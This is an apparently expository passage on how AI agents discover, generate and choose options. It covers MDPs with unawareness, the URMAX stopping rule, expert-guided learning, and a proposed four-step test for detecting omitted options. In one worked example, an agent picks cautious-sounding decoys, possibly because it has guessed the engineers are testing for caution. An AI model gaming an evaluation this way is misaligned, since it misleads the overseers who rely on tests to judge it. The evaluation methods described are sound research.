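*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models the discovery of new actions directly. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a standard model of repeated choice, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The paper adds a record of which actions the agent knows at the start and a special action, *explore*, which the agent can take in any state. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring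 means thinking, which uses time on the clock.

The chance of success is the discovery probability D(j, t). This is the probability that the t-th try in a given state reveals a new action, if j actions remain to be found there and the first t − 1 tries have failed. How it changes with t depends on the search:

- Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has a limited surface to check, so each failure makes the next try more likely to succeed.
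- Someone looking for a proof may become discouraged, so the probability falls.
- An agent that tests random actions from a fixed set has the same chance every time.

The service agent searches in the third way when it draws more candidates from its language model. If the only useful option it lacks is a rollback, and the model proposes a rollback in one draw out of a hundred, D(1, t) is 0.01 for every t. If the only one it lacks is the message to the owner, which the model cannot represent, D(1, t) is zero for every t.

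### A search that may never succeed

Halpern and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. The agent knows the first action. It also knows that the second exists and exactly how much better it is, but not how to perform it, like a mathematician who knows what a proof would be worth but not how it goes. The probability of discovering the second action on try t is D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the first try succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on.

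The probability that t tries all fail is the product of the separate probabilities of failure. Each factor splits in two:

1 − 1/(k + 1)² = k/(k + 1) × (k + 2)/(k + 1).

The product is therefore (1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × …, in which 3/2 cancels 2/3, 4/3 cancels 3/4, and so on. Only the first and last terms remain, so

P(t failures) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The chance that the agent has still not found the better action is 75% after one try, 54.5% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It never falls below one half, so an agent that explores forever has at least an even chance of never finding that action. If the known action gives a reward of 10 and the unknown one gives 12, no method of choosing can have an expected reward above 11.

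### When an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible

Whether the agent is certain to find the action depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. If every term is below one, the probability that the agent never finds it is above zero exactly when this sum is finite. In the example it is about 0.64.

Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum is infinite, an agent can learn to play near-optimally. For any margin of error and any probability below one, it will eventually earn an average reward within that margin of the best possible, with at least that probability. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, there is some fixed amount by which every algorithm falls short of the best possible average reward in at least one problem consistent with what the agent knows. This holds even if the agent knows all the states, the total number of actions, everything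 about the actions it already has, and the highest possible reward.

The negative result also requires that there is an action left to find, that the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can achieve, and that there are at least two states. With two or more states, knowing that five actions are missing doesn't help, because perhaps only one of them is available in the state where the agent needs it. If there is only one state, all five are available there, and the negative result requires the sum of D(5, t) to be finite.

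The condition that no try is certain to succeed excludes searches such as looking for a key that must be in one of ten drawers. The sum over the ten drawers is finite, but if the first nine don't hold the key, the tenth try is certain to succeed.

### URMAX and its stopping rule

The algorithm URMAX achieves the positive result. It extends Brafman and Tennenholtz's RMAX, which learns what known actions do. RMAX treats any action it has not tried often enough in a state as leading to the highest possible reward forever. This optimistic assumption makes it keep trying such actions, and once it has enough data on one, it replaces the assumption with the results it observed.

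URMAX treats exploring in the same way. It starts by assuming that exploring is as good as anything could be. Once it has explored K₀ times in a state, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity and never does so again. K₀ is the smallest number M for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, M) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is the number of states and δ is the chance of failure that the agent accepts overall. The rule works because 1 − D is never more than e^(−D), so the probability that M tries all fail is at most e to the power of minus this sum. By the time the agent stops, that is at most δ/(4N).

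With 10 states and a δ of 0.05, the right-hand side is ln 800, or about 6.68. If D is always 0.01, the agent explores 669 times in each state, or 6,690 times in all. Each state takes more than the 299 draws that gave the service agent a 95% chance of a rollback, because URMAX allows only a 1 in 800 chance of missing an action in any one state.

| Discovery probability | Tries per state (K₀) |
|---|---|
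| 0.01 on every try | 669 |
| 1/(t + 1) on try t | 1,220 |
| Falls so fast that the sum after M tries is only ln(ln M + 1) | about 10³⁴⁷ |
| 1/(t + 1)² on try t | no number is enough |

In the third row the sum is infinite, so the agent can learn in principle, but not in any realistic time. Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than URMAX in this respect. They conclude that if a robot would take exponentially long to discover the actions it needs, engineers should design those actions by hand. Flying a helicopter is easier to learn because the controls have only four dimensions. If designers divide these into finitely many settings and the program tests them at random, the discovery probability is constant.

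K₀ only ensures that the agent probably finds *a* new action if there is one. An agent that finds one has to start counting again before it can be confident that there isn't another.

URMAX also works if the agent doesn't know how many states and actions there are or how high rewards can be. It begins with low guesses, restarts if it discovers that one is wrong, and otherwise keeps raising them. Between rounds it follows its current best policy for long enough that exploring hardly lowers its average reward. Since K₀ grows with the guessed number of states, this version never permanently stops exploring.

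### What the guarantee assumes

URMAX has to know D. Halpern and colleagues introduce D as the agent's subjective probability, but their proofs require it to be the true chance of discovery. Suppose the agent believes that each try succeeds with probability 0.01 when the true probability is 0.001. It still stops after 669 tries, but if there is an action to find, there is a 51% chance (0.999⁶⁶⁹) that it has missed it. The agent cannot detect the mistake from its failures, since it would also have failed if there had been nothing to find.

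The guarantee also assumes that having more actions left to find never makes finding one harder. Halpern and colleagues give a counterexample, D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), for which the probability of t failures in a row is j/(t + j). An agent that knows at most 10 actions are missing can be 95% sure of finding one within 190 tries. Without such a limit, it can conclude little from 190 failures, because 1,710 actions might be missing, in which case it had a 90% chance of failing every time.

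The model's largest gap is that it treats exploring as a black box. The service agent could draw more candidates, read the manual, or ask an engineer, and these have different chances of revealing the option of messaging the owner. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it may make sense to have several explore actions. A designer would then need a discovery probability for each, and a long run of failures with one would be little evidence about the others.

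Rong later applied the model to robot motion. Her 2016 work used a problem with around 1,000 states, in which the explore action revealed useful movements at random, according to *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019).

### Learning from an expert

Innes and Lascarides replace random discovery with an expert who already knows the whole problem. Their agent may lack actions and also *variables*, the features that distinguish one state from another. It cannot perform an action or observe a feature that it is unaware of. Three kinds of exchange extend its awareness:

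1. If the agent has been doing badly and a better action was available, the expert tells it so. The action may be one it has never heard of.
2. If two pieces of advice seem to conflict, the agent asks what differed between the two situations, and the expert names a variable.
3. If the agent cannot explain the rewards it receives, it asks which other variable affects them.

Suppose an engineer tells the service agent that it should have restarted on Monday and patched on Tuesday, although the two failures looked the same to the agent. The conflict shows that the failures differed in some way the agent doesn't represent. The agent can ask about that difference without knowing what it is, and the engineer might answer that the owner had changed a setting on Tuesday.

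When the agent learns of a new variable, it keeps the relative probabilities of its old hypotheses about what affects what, much as in reverse Bayesianism. It also reserves a share of probability for hypotheses that include the new variable. In the experiments, this share was 10% for each hypothesis about what influences an old variable.

The expert corrects a mistake only if a minimum time has passed since her last comment and either the agent's recent losses exceed a set tolerance or it is taking too long to finish the task. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below this tolerance if every variable matters to the best policy and the best policy always finishes the task.

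They tested the method on two problems.

| | Coffee Robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy coffee and deliver it | Shape, paint and join two parts |
| Combinations of state and action | 256 | 774,144 |
| Actions known at the start | 1 of 4 | 4 of 14 |
| Variables known at the start | 1 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
| Steps per run | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Number of runs | 50 | 20 |

The agent learned optimal behaviour on both problems. It learned faster than a version that discarded its estimates whenever it discovered something, so keeping old beliefs was useful here even though the list of hypotheses had changed.

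In Coffee Robot, an agent with a very tolerant expert typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. It delivered the coffee and sometimes got wet, and the expert considered that good enough. The omission mattered, because the agent would have preferred to take the umbrella, but the loss was small. In Factory, where there was much more to discover, the expert's tolerance had a larger effect on how quickly the agent learned.

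An expert can suggest an option that an agent would never find by sampling. But the expert in Innes and Lascarides's experiments was a program that knew the optimal policy and never made a mistake. A real engineer might be unaware of the same options as the agent, and so could not suggest them. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

### Surprises from familiar actions

An agent may also learn something new by trying an action it already knows. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that is unsure which causes have which effects. Each of its actions sets some variables and lets it observe others.

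One example from Halpern, Piermont and Vierø is a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed them. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but bred snakes escape and he gets −5, so he has to rethink. Their other example is a tribe that prays before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never learn that they are wrong. The researchers call this a *steady state*, meaning that the best action according to the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change them.

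Ordinary calculations of the value of information don't help the tribe. They tell an agent what it might learn about the theories it already has, and the tribe is certain of its theory. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore add a term for evidence that none of the agent's theories could explain. In simplified notation, the value of action a is

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × W(a).

ξ(a) is the probability that the action produces such a surprise, v* is the agent's best guess at the value of having its picture of the world overturned, and W(a) is what the action is worth otherwise, including its effect on later choices.

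Suppose restarting is worth 6 and the service agent expects no surprises from it. The agent could instead run an unfamiliar diagnostic command, which has a 10% chance of revealing something unforeseen and is worth 2 if it doesn't. The diagnostic is the better choice if 0.1v* + 0.9 × 2 > 6, so v* must be more than 42. If restarting were worth 3, v* would only need to be more than 12.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø conclude that the unknown is attractive only when known prospects are poor. This is true if v* is moderate, but if v* is 100, the agent would run the diagnostic instead of a restart worth 11. An agent that explores only when things are going badly will also tend to miss improvements on a tolerable routine, such as the tribe's.

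Their model has no unknown actions. One could extend it by treating "think of more options" as an action and letting ξ be the chance that it turns up a good one. The model also doesn't specify how ξ changes with experience. If ξ falls after every try that turns up nothing, the agent will eventually settle on a familiar action, and its beliefs may still be false when it does.

### When to stop

K₀ is a cautious rule because URMAX aims to maximize long-run average reward, which no finite amount of exploration lowers. The service agent, however, deals with customers who cannot pay, and its exploration may affect them. Halpern, Rong and Saxena mention learning on a limited budget as a topic for later work.

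An agent with limited time could compare the expected gain from one more try with the value of the time it takes. Suppose the service agent thinks there is an even chance that a useful option is missing. If there is one, each try has a 0.01 probability of finding it, and it would be worth 4 more than the best known option. Each try takes time worth 0.01. The first try is worth making because its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02, which is more than 0.01.

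Each failed try makes it less likely that there is anything to find. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an option is missing after t failed tries is 0.99ᵗ / (0.99ᵗ + 1). Another try is worth making only while this probability is above 0.25, so the agent should stop after 110 failed tries, far fewer than 669. If it could use the new option in a hundred similar failures, a discovery would be worth 400 and it should stop only after 596 failed tries. Searching for new options is therefore easier to justify between emergencies than during one, if the agent can remember what it finds.

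The agent stops because further tries are unlikely to succeed, which doesn't imply that the list is complete. In this example, it gives up while it still thinks there is a 25% chance that something is missing. If the discovery probability is instead 1/(t + 1)², with the same costs and gains, the agent should stop after only ten failures, when it still thinks there is a 35% chance that an option is missing. Even if it never stopped, that probability would not fall below one third.

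In a search like the one for the power button, by contrast, each failure makes the next try more likely to succeed, so if the search was worth starting, it is worth continuing until the button is found or every place has been checked. Suppose there is an even chance that the phone has no button, and that otherwise the button is equally likely to be in any of 100 places. The first place has a 0.5% chance of containing it. After 99 failures, the last place has about a 1% chance.

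### Whether a value for the unknown is arbitrary

These calculations require a number, v*, for how good an undiscovered option would be. One might object that any such number is arbitrary, since the agent has no idea what it is valuing. Two agents with the same experience could use different values of v*, and one would search all day while the other never searched.

In Karni and Vierø's account, the value of x describes an attitude revealed by a person's choices, and it needs no more justification than a preference for tea over coffee. This works well for describing people, but it doesn't help a designer choose a value for a planner.

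Even if it leaves the number out, an agent that never searches acts as though undiscovered options were worthless or impossible to find. Karni and Vierø also describe a later model by Grant and Quiggin that doesn't use probabilities of surprise. It divides surprises into good and bad, and ranks every act that may lead to a good surprise above every act that leads to none. A planner that followed this ranking would choose the slightest chance of a good surprise over an excellent known option.

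Past discoveries provide a better guide. If the last ten options the agent discovered improved its results by 4 on average, 4 is a reasonable first estimate for the next. Grant and Quiggin use induction to judge whether something is missing, and this method extends it to estimate what the missing option is worth. The estimate may be biased, however, because it draws only on options the agent has found. Those it has never found may be of a different kind and may be worth much more.

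Often the agent doesn't need to know exactly how much the missing option would be worth. In the stopping example, the first try is worthwhile if that option would be worth at least 2 more than the best known one. If the best known option is worth 10 and a full recovery with no side effects would be worth 11, no way of fixing the service can improve on it by more than 1, so the agent should not search. If the best known option is worth 3, the agent only has to judge whether an improvement of at least 2 is plausible.

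Assigning a value to an unknown option is also less risky than assigning one to an unknown consequence. The patient who takes the new medication has to live with whatever it does to her, so x may be much worse than failure. An agent that discovers an option can usually decline to use it. It then loses only the resources it used in searching, unless the discovery makes it exploitable, as it did Alice in the game of Chicken, or distorts its other judgements.

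## Telling failure to generate an option from failure to choose it

Searching for new options helps an agent only if it would choose them. Suppose the service agent restarts the program when asking the owner would have been better. Its engineers need to know whether the agent never considered asking her, or considered it and ranked it below restarting. In the first case they should improve how the agent generates options, and in the second how it compares them. The agent restarts the program in both cases, so a poor final choice does not show that it omitted an option.

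### Splitting the loss

Suppose the best response to a certain failure is a rollback, worth 12. The agent's candidates are a restart, worth 6, and a tested patch, worth 10, and it restarts. It loses 2 because the rollback was not among its candidates and another 4 because it chose the worse candidate. If o is the best available option, b the best candidate and c the agent's choice, then

V(o) − V(c) = [V(o) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)].

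The first bracket is the loss from generation, and the second is the loss from selection. Adding the rollback to the list may not recover even the generation loss, because an agent that prefers a restart to a tested patch may also prefer the restart to a rollback.

*CriticJEPA* (2026), a paper on planning with learned world models, splits a plan's loss in the same way and derives a limit on the selection loss. An agent that picks c over b must have predicted at least as high a value for c. Its selection loss is therefore at most the largest prediction error on its list minus the smallest, so an error that is the same for every candidate causes no selection loss. If the agent overrates the restart by 3 and underrates the patch by 2, it predicts 9 and 8, restarts, and loses 4, which is within the limit of 3 − (−2) = 5.

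In the paper's experiment, a simulator ran eight candidate plans per source from each of 300 saved states in a maze, so the researchers knew which plan was best. The model picked the best of eight 27.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, but only 12.0% of the time when the candidates came from a search procedure. An agent's ability to choose well thus depends on the candidates it is given, so a test of its selection should use candidates the agent generated itself.

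*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (Voboril and Szeider, 2026) gives figures for both kinds of loss. A constraint model describes a problem, such as scheduling jobs on machines, to a program that searches for solutions. Rewriting the description can help the program find better ones. For each of 15 problems, Voboril and Szeider had a language model generate rewrites of the description, picked the one that did best on three training instances, and tested it on ten new instances.

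| Method | Test instances improved, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 64 |
| Best of 5 | 101 |
| Best of 10 | 110 |
| Best of 20 | 106 |
| Oracle's choice from the same 20 | 128 |

For each problem, the oracle picks the candidate that does best on the test instances, which no real agent could know in advance. Choosing from 20 candidates left 44 instances unimproved, and the oracle's choices would have improved 22 of them. The other 22 are not all omissions. On a knapsack-packing problem, a more elaborate version of the system improved none of 100 test results, perhaps because the original description left nothing to improve. The oracle's score is also somewhat inflated, because picking the winner after the test benefits from luck.

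With five candidates and a simple check, the model improved 37 more instances than in the first row, so the 86 it failed to improve there were not all beyond its ability. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 20 brought no further gain, which suggests that selection had become the main limit.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks in a computer terminal. At every turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and another selected which to carry out. Accuracy rose by 5–10%. The selecting model could not add actions of its own, so better actions must already have been among the proposals. However, the selecting models were more capable than the proposing models, so the gain does not show that the proposing models would have recognised the better actions themselves.

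### A four-step test

To find out whether an agent omitted an option that it would have preferred, evaluators have to examine its candidates, its preferences and its abilities separately. No study described here does all of this, but their methods fit together into one test:

1. Restore the agent to the same saved state many times, let it work without prompting, and record every option that it lists, mentions in its reasoning or tries.
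2. Compare this record with a *reference set*, a list of options that the evaluators have drawn up for the situation.
3. Add an absent option to the agent's own list, in varied order and among decoys, and let the agent choose.
4. Have the agent carry out the option from the same saved state, and measure the result.

Step 3 checks whether the omission matters by the agent's own standard, and step 4 checks whether the option was really available to it.

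| Proposes it unprompted | Chooses it when listed | Carries it out well | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Usually | Yes | An omission that matters |
| Rarely | Usually | No | The agent lacks the skill as well as the idea |
| Rarely | Rarely | Yes | The agent would have rejected it anyway |
| Often | Rarely | Yes | The agent considers it and rejects it |
| Often | Usually | Yes | The original poor choice was an unlucky run |

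An agent that rejects a good option may have misjudged the option's results or may not value them. Evaluators can tell which by showing the agent what happened in step 4 and letting it choose again. If it still prefers the restart after seeing that the rollback worked better, its values probably explain the choice.

A claim that an agent "rarely" proposes an option should include a rate. If an option never appears in 100 runs, the agent may still propose it in up to about 3% of runs, at 95% confidence. The test also misses any option that is absent from both the reference set and the agent's list.

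### Recording what the agent proposes

A record of the candidates an agent considers is never quite complete. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* that a model may consider products it never names. Asking it to list them can reveal them, but can also change what it recommends. Evaluators should therefore record runs without this request first, and ask for a full list only in separate runs. An option that appears only in the requested lists is unproposed, because the agent can evidently express it.

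Hallak and colleagues tried such lists on requests for product advice from Reddit. Their reference set for each request was the products that people had named in reply. They asked Llama-70B for three lists of 20 plausible products, merged them, kept up to 40 names, and had the model choose from those.

| Product | Requests | Lists with a reference product | Reference product chosen, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|
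| Cars | 171 | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Laptops | 176 | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Headphones | 49 | 57.1% | 39.3% |

With laptops, the model nearly always listed a product from the replies but chose something else more than half the time, so adding names to the list would have changed little. With headphones, 43% of the lists contained no reference product.

The model may have information about a product and still omit it even from a list of 40 names, because the product might have come 41st or the model might have rated it unsuitable. In another experiment, Hallak and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce a product's name with and without the customer's request. For 28 of 69 absent cars, the request made the name more likely, but not likely enough to get it onto the list. The model seems to have associated these cars with the request, which makes them unproposed rather than missing.

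Evaluators also have to decide when two candidates count as the same option, since a list that looks varied may contain only ways of restarting. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different solutions agents found to text-based puzzles. Each stage of a puzzle has four solutions. In one puzzle, for example, the player can deal with a beehive by putting on protective clothing, calming the bees with smoke, phoning the experts whose number is on a flyer, or luring the swarm to another tree. The agents had four attempts, and after each success the researchers blocked the solution that had worked.

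The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 30 of the 56 solutions (53.6%), while people found 79.9% on average. A language model also rated the originality of the agents' unsuccessful attempts and the reasoning behind them. Qwen3-235B scored almost the same as Claude on originality (2.76 for both) but found only 22 solutions. Original ideas for single steps do not necessarily produce a different way of reaching the goal. All the models tended to replace one tool with another that worked on the same principle, so counting their ideas would have overestimated how many real alternatives they had.

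Park and colleagues think that seeing the goal and the record of past failures leads models to discard ideas before proposing them. They built an agent that, when stuck, lists possible actions without seeing either, then looks at both and chooses. It found more solutions with all four models they tried. If their explanation is right, some options go unlisted because the agent rejected them too early, so an apparent failure to generate an option may be a failure to choose it. Evaluators can use a similar method by asking for candidates both with and without the goal in view. If an option such as a rollback appears only when the goal is hidden, the agent can produce the idea, but something about how the goal directs its search keeps it off the list.

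### Blocking the first choice

An agent may also stop looking once it finds an option that seems good enough. For example, the record may contain only a restart, although the agent would have thought of a rollback if restarting had been impossible. Evaluators can check this by disabling the restart and seeing whether the agent comes up with a rollback.

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Hell or High Water*. Their test has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions that an agent can call. Every question has at least two solutions that share no function, and none needs more than three steps. When the agent calls the first function of a solution, the researchers can disable that function, which leaves at least one other solution intact. An agent that was good at finding alternatives would answer as many questions with functions disabled as without. But every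 model they tested did worse, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which are now old.

Accuracy fell even when the researchers gave the agent all the necessary functions, so trouble finding them does not fully explain the drop. The more irrelevant functions they added, the worse the agent coped with the failure. This does not prove that the agents considered the backup plan and rejected it. The plan often consists of two functions, with the output of one serving as the input of the other, and an agent can see both without thinking of combining them. In step 3 of the test, the evaluators should therefore add the whole plan to the agent's list, not just the separate functions.

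### Adding the absent option

Another experiment by Hallak and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether agents prefer the options absent from their answers. For each of 150 requests for a car, they first picked a car from the online replies, then had six models make three recommendations each. Whenever a model recommended a different car, they gave it the request again in a fresh conversation, along with both cars, without saying where either came from. They presented the pair in both orders and let the model call a tie or abstain.

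The models preferred the car from the replies in both orders in only 1.9% to 6.5% of these disagreements, so by the model's own standard, leaving out that car usually didn't matter. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 26 of 402. In a similar experiment with laptops, the rates were 11.0% for GPT-5.4 and 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures don't show that the original advice was good or that the models omitted nothing they would have preferred, because each comparison covered only one alternative, which came from a Reddit thread and not from an expert. Where the alternative won, the model may have considered it the first time and misjudged it, rather than failed to think of it.

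The order of the options made a large difference for the smallest model, Llama-8B. It preferred the alternative at the lowest rate of any model, in 7 of 367 comparisons, but in another 94 it chose whichever car came first. If the researchers had always put the alternative first, Llama-8B would have chosen it at least 101 times, or 28%, and would have seemed to omit more good options than any other model.

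An agent can also pass over a listed option because it fails to see that the option meets the agent's goal. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) compared generating a solution with picking one from a menu. In one of its problems, each person owns a house and ranks all the houses. The task is to find a reallocation such that no group could trade its original houses among its members and leave at least one of them better off and none worse off. GPT-5.2 found a valid reallocation in every solvable case with ten people, but in 10% of solvable cases with thirty.

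The models, all from 2025, often picked a wrong answer from a menu of four or five when a valid one was available, even though checking ready-made answers should be easier than generating one. Nearly all of these wrong answers met a weaker version of the requirement. In a separate analysis, the models' reasoning often indicated that they were aiming for a property that their chosen answer lacked. So if an agent passes over an added option, evaluators should check whether it can say what the option would achieve before concluding that it prefers something else.

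Hosseini and colleagues also tried adding "none of the above" to the menu. No model chose it when the menu contained a valid answer. When the menu contained none, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. Evaluators can add the same entry to the service agent's list to test whether the agent thinks the list is inadequate. Choosing the entry is some evidence that it does, but not choosing it is only very weak evidence that the agent considers the list complete.

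### Long lists and giveaway decoys

Adding options can make an agent choose worse. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models questions with one correct answer among 5 to 160 options. Accuracy fell as the list grew, on every task and for every family of models. Models found it especially hard to pick a correct answer near the end of a long list, because they strongly favored early entries. Padding the question with irrelevant text did not have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the decline.

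An evaluator who adds a rollback to the end of a list of 100 candidates may therefore conclude that the agent rejects rollbacks, when the agent has barely considered the one it was given. Lin and colleagues found that it helps to split the list into small groups and compare the winners, or to combine the answers from several shuffled orders. With 160 options, each method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 percentage points on two tasks. For the service agent, merging duplicates first would help, so that 13 identical restarts become one entry.

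The other options on the list can also affect whether the agent chooses the added one. In one experiment, Hallak and colleagues mixed a product from the online replies with four popular ones. They later noticed that always choosing the least popular product, without reading the request, would beat every model's score. Their models did not have the popularity figures, but a model may have a rough idea of how well known a product is. Similarly, if evaluators add a rollback to a list of restarts, the agent could choose it because it is the odd one out. Good decoys are as unusual as the added option and take as many words to describe, but would not solve the problem. If the agent chooses them as often as the rollback, it is not responding to the merits of rolling back.

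Showing the agent an option gives it a hint, and adding decoys only partly solves this problem. The agent may infer that somebody thought the option worth including, and it no longer has to ask whether there is anything else to try. Step 3 therefore shows what the agent prefers after receiving help. Leaving out who suggested the option reduces this effect, and an extra run with only the decoys added shows how strongly the agent is drawn to any new entry.

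### Knowing the option but executing it badly

A seemingly simpler test is to tell the agent the better option, without offering a choice, and see whether its results improve. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 research tasks taken from published papers on language models, scored so that the papers' own solutions would get about 80. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hint describing the known solution. They estimate that an experienced researcher could reach about 80% of the score by following the hint.

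| Type of task | Score with the hint | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Constructing data | 15.21 | 25.47 |
| Filtering data | 16.87 | 30.89 |
| Augmenting data | 1.00 | 22.73 |
| Designing a loss function | 22.65 | 12.98 |
| Designing a reward | 15.06 | 11.56 |
| Building software around a model | 21.04 | 36.63 |
| Weighted average | 13.88 | 24.01 |

The hint helped only in the two areas that required the most exploration. Elsewhere the agent did better with its own simpler methods, because it made mistakes when it tried to reproduce the known solution. The 20 tasks are spread over six areas, so the result for each area is uncertain, but the drop in the average is large.

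The known solutions would seem worse than the agent's own ideas if evaluators looked only at these scores, when in fact the agent could not execute the known solutions. Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake, crediting the idea in a hint for a better score that came from the hint's detailed instructions. They can guard against this by giving a second group of runs equally detailed instructions for an option the agent already proposes, such as the tested patch.

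In another of these research tasks, an agent had 21 hours left but stopped a training run that needed about ten, to try something faster. An agent that behaves this way could choose a good option, start on it and abandon it before it produces results.

### Testing for a cautious option

Cautious options, such as asking someone or waiting, are easy to overlook in a test. They leave few traces when an agent doesn't take them, and a reference set of technical fixes will not include them. For example, the service agent's engineers could not use such a set alone to find out whether the agent omits the option of asking the owner what she changed last night.

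They save the state of the system during a failure and run the agent from it 100 times. The agent chooses a restart in 70 runs, a patch in 25 and freeing disk space in 5, and its reasoning never mentions the owner. Their reference set of options, drawn from how engineers handled earlier failures, includes sending her a message. They first check that the agent's instructions allow it to contact her and that it has a way to send messages, since otherwise it may not have mentioned her because it wasn't allowed or able to contact her.

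Next they add the message and two decoys to the agent's list of three. One decoy is to ask the hosting company about the temperature of its machines, and the other is to ask a colleague who has never worked on the service. Both are cautious and polite but useless. The agent chooses from the six entries 120 times, and each entry appears in each position 20 times. The results could look like this.

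| Choice | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 84 | 30 | 4 |
| Either decoy | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Restart, patch or free disk space | 30 | 36 | 114 |

Result A suggests that the agent prefers asking the owner and had left that option out. In result B, it chooses each decoy about as often as asking the owner, so it is probably drawn to anything that sounds careful, perhaps because it has guessed that the engineers are testing for caution. In result C, it prefers to act. If it gives as its reason that a reply would take an hour, but the owner usually answers within five minutes, the engineers should correct that belief and repeat the test.

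There is some evidence that a recent model can recognise when to hold back if it is given the options. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra menus of four answers, two for going ahead and two for intervening instead. Only one answer was correct, and it appeared equally often in each position. The model picked it in 1,054 of 1,080 cases (97.6%). But a model that chooses this well from a menu might still never include asking when it has to write its own list.

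After result A, the engineers have the agent carry out the option. It has to find the owner's address, ask a question she can answer, wait for her reply and use what she writes. If it messages her but restarts the service ten seconds later, it has not carried out the option, and adding the option to its list would not help until it learns to wait.

A final check uses a much weaker hint than a menu. The engineers add one line to the agent's instructions that gives the owner's name and address without suggesting that anyone write to her, and they run the agent another 100 times. In a control group, the added line names the hosting company instead. If the agent writes to the owner in 60 runs and in none of the control runs, mentioning her was enough to bring the option to mind. The line might also have convinced the agent that it was allowed to contact her. The engineers can rule that out by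 giving both groups a general permission, such as "you may contact anyone who works here".

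## Finding options that nobody has listed

The test in the previous section would miss an option that neither the service agent nor its engineers have thought of, such as sending payments through a backup provider. To find such options, or at least to estimate how much they have missed, evaluators need methods that don't start from their own list.

### Solving a small problem completely

If a problem is small enough, a computer can find the best plan by checking every possibility. Suppose the engineers build a simulator of the payment service with 12 commands. There are 12 + 12² + 12³ + 12⁴ = 22,620 plans of up to four steps. At ten seconds per plan, a computer could run them all in under three days. With up to six steps there are about 3.3 million plans, which would take more than a year.

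*Backward induction* avoids running whole plans. The computer first finds the best command and its value in each situation when one step remains, then uses these values to find the best command when two steps remain, and so on. If the simulator has 500 situations and 12 commands, and each command always has the same result in the same situation, the computer has to simulate only 500 × 12 = 6,000 combinations, however long the plans are.

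The engineers can then compare the best plan with the agent's candidates. If the best plan is worth 12 and the best candidate is worth 10, they know the agent omitted a better option, without anyone having to think of that option in advance. The calculation has to use the agent's own values, since otherwise it may find plans that only the engineers would prefer.

Most real problems are far too large for this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that researchers can calculate exactly how exploitable a strategy is in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. However, a computer can often solve part of a large problem. If each side in a chess game has about 30 moves to choose from, a computer can check whether a player can force checkmate in two moves by examining about 30³ = 27,000 sequences, and the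 right answer is then beyond dispute. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found about 2,000 positions with a forced checkmate in two moves where the neural network of a leading chess program, Leela Chess Zero, ranks a different move first.

A complete solution covers only the actions in the model, as do the guarantees for abstract planning. When working in the real service, the agent may also omit options that it would propose in a simpler copy.

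### Estimating how much is still unseen

Evaluators can estimate how often an agent will propose something new without knowing what it will propose. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to catch. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones. It also describes an analysis of Shakespeare's vocabulary, which estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in his works.

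The usual method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from his wartime work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). If f₁ kinds of item appear exactly once in n draws, the probability that the next draw will be of a new kind is about f₁/n. For example, if the engineers draw 200 plans from the service agent and 12 kinds of plan appear exactly once, the probability that the next plan will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

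To see why this works, imagine that each of the 200 plans in turn had come last. It would have been new if and only if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 12 of them. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact relationship. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1),

which is also the expected total probability of the kinds still unseen after n − 1 draws.

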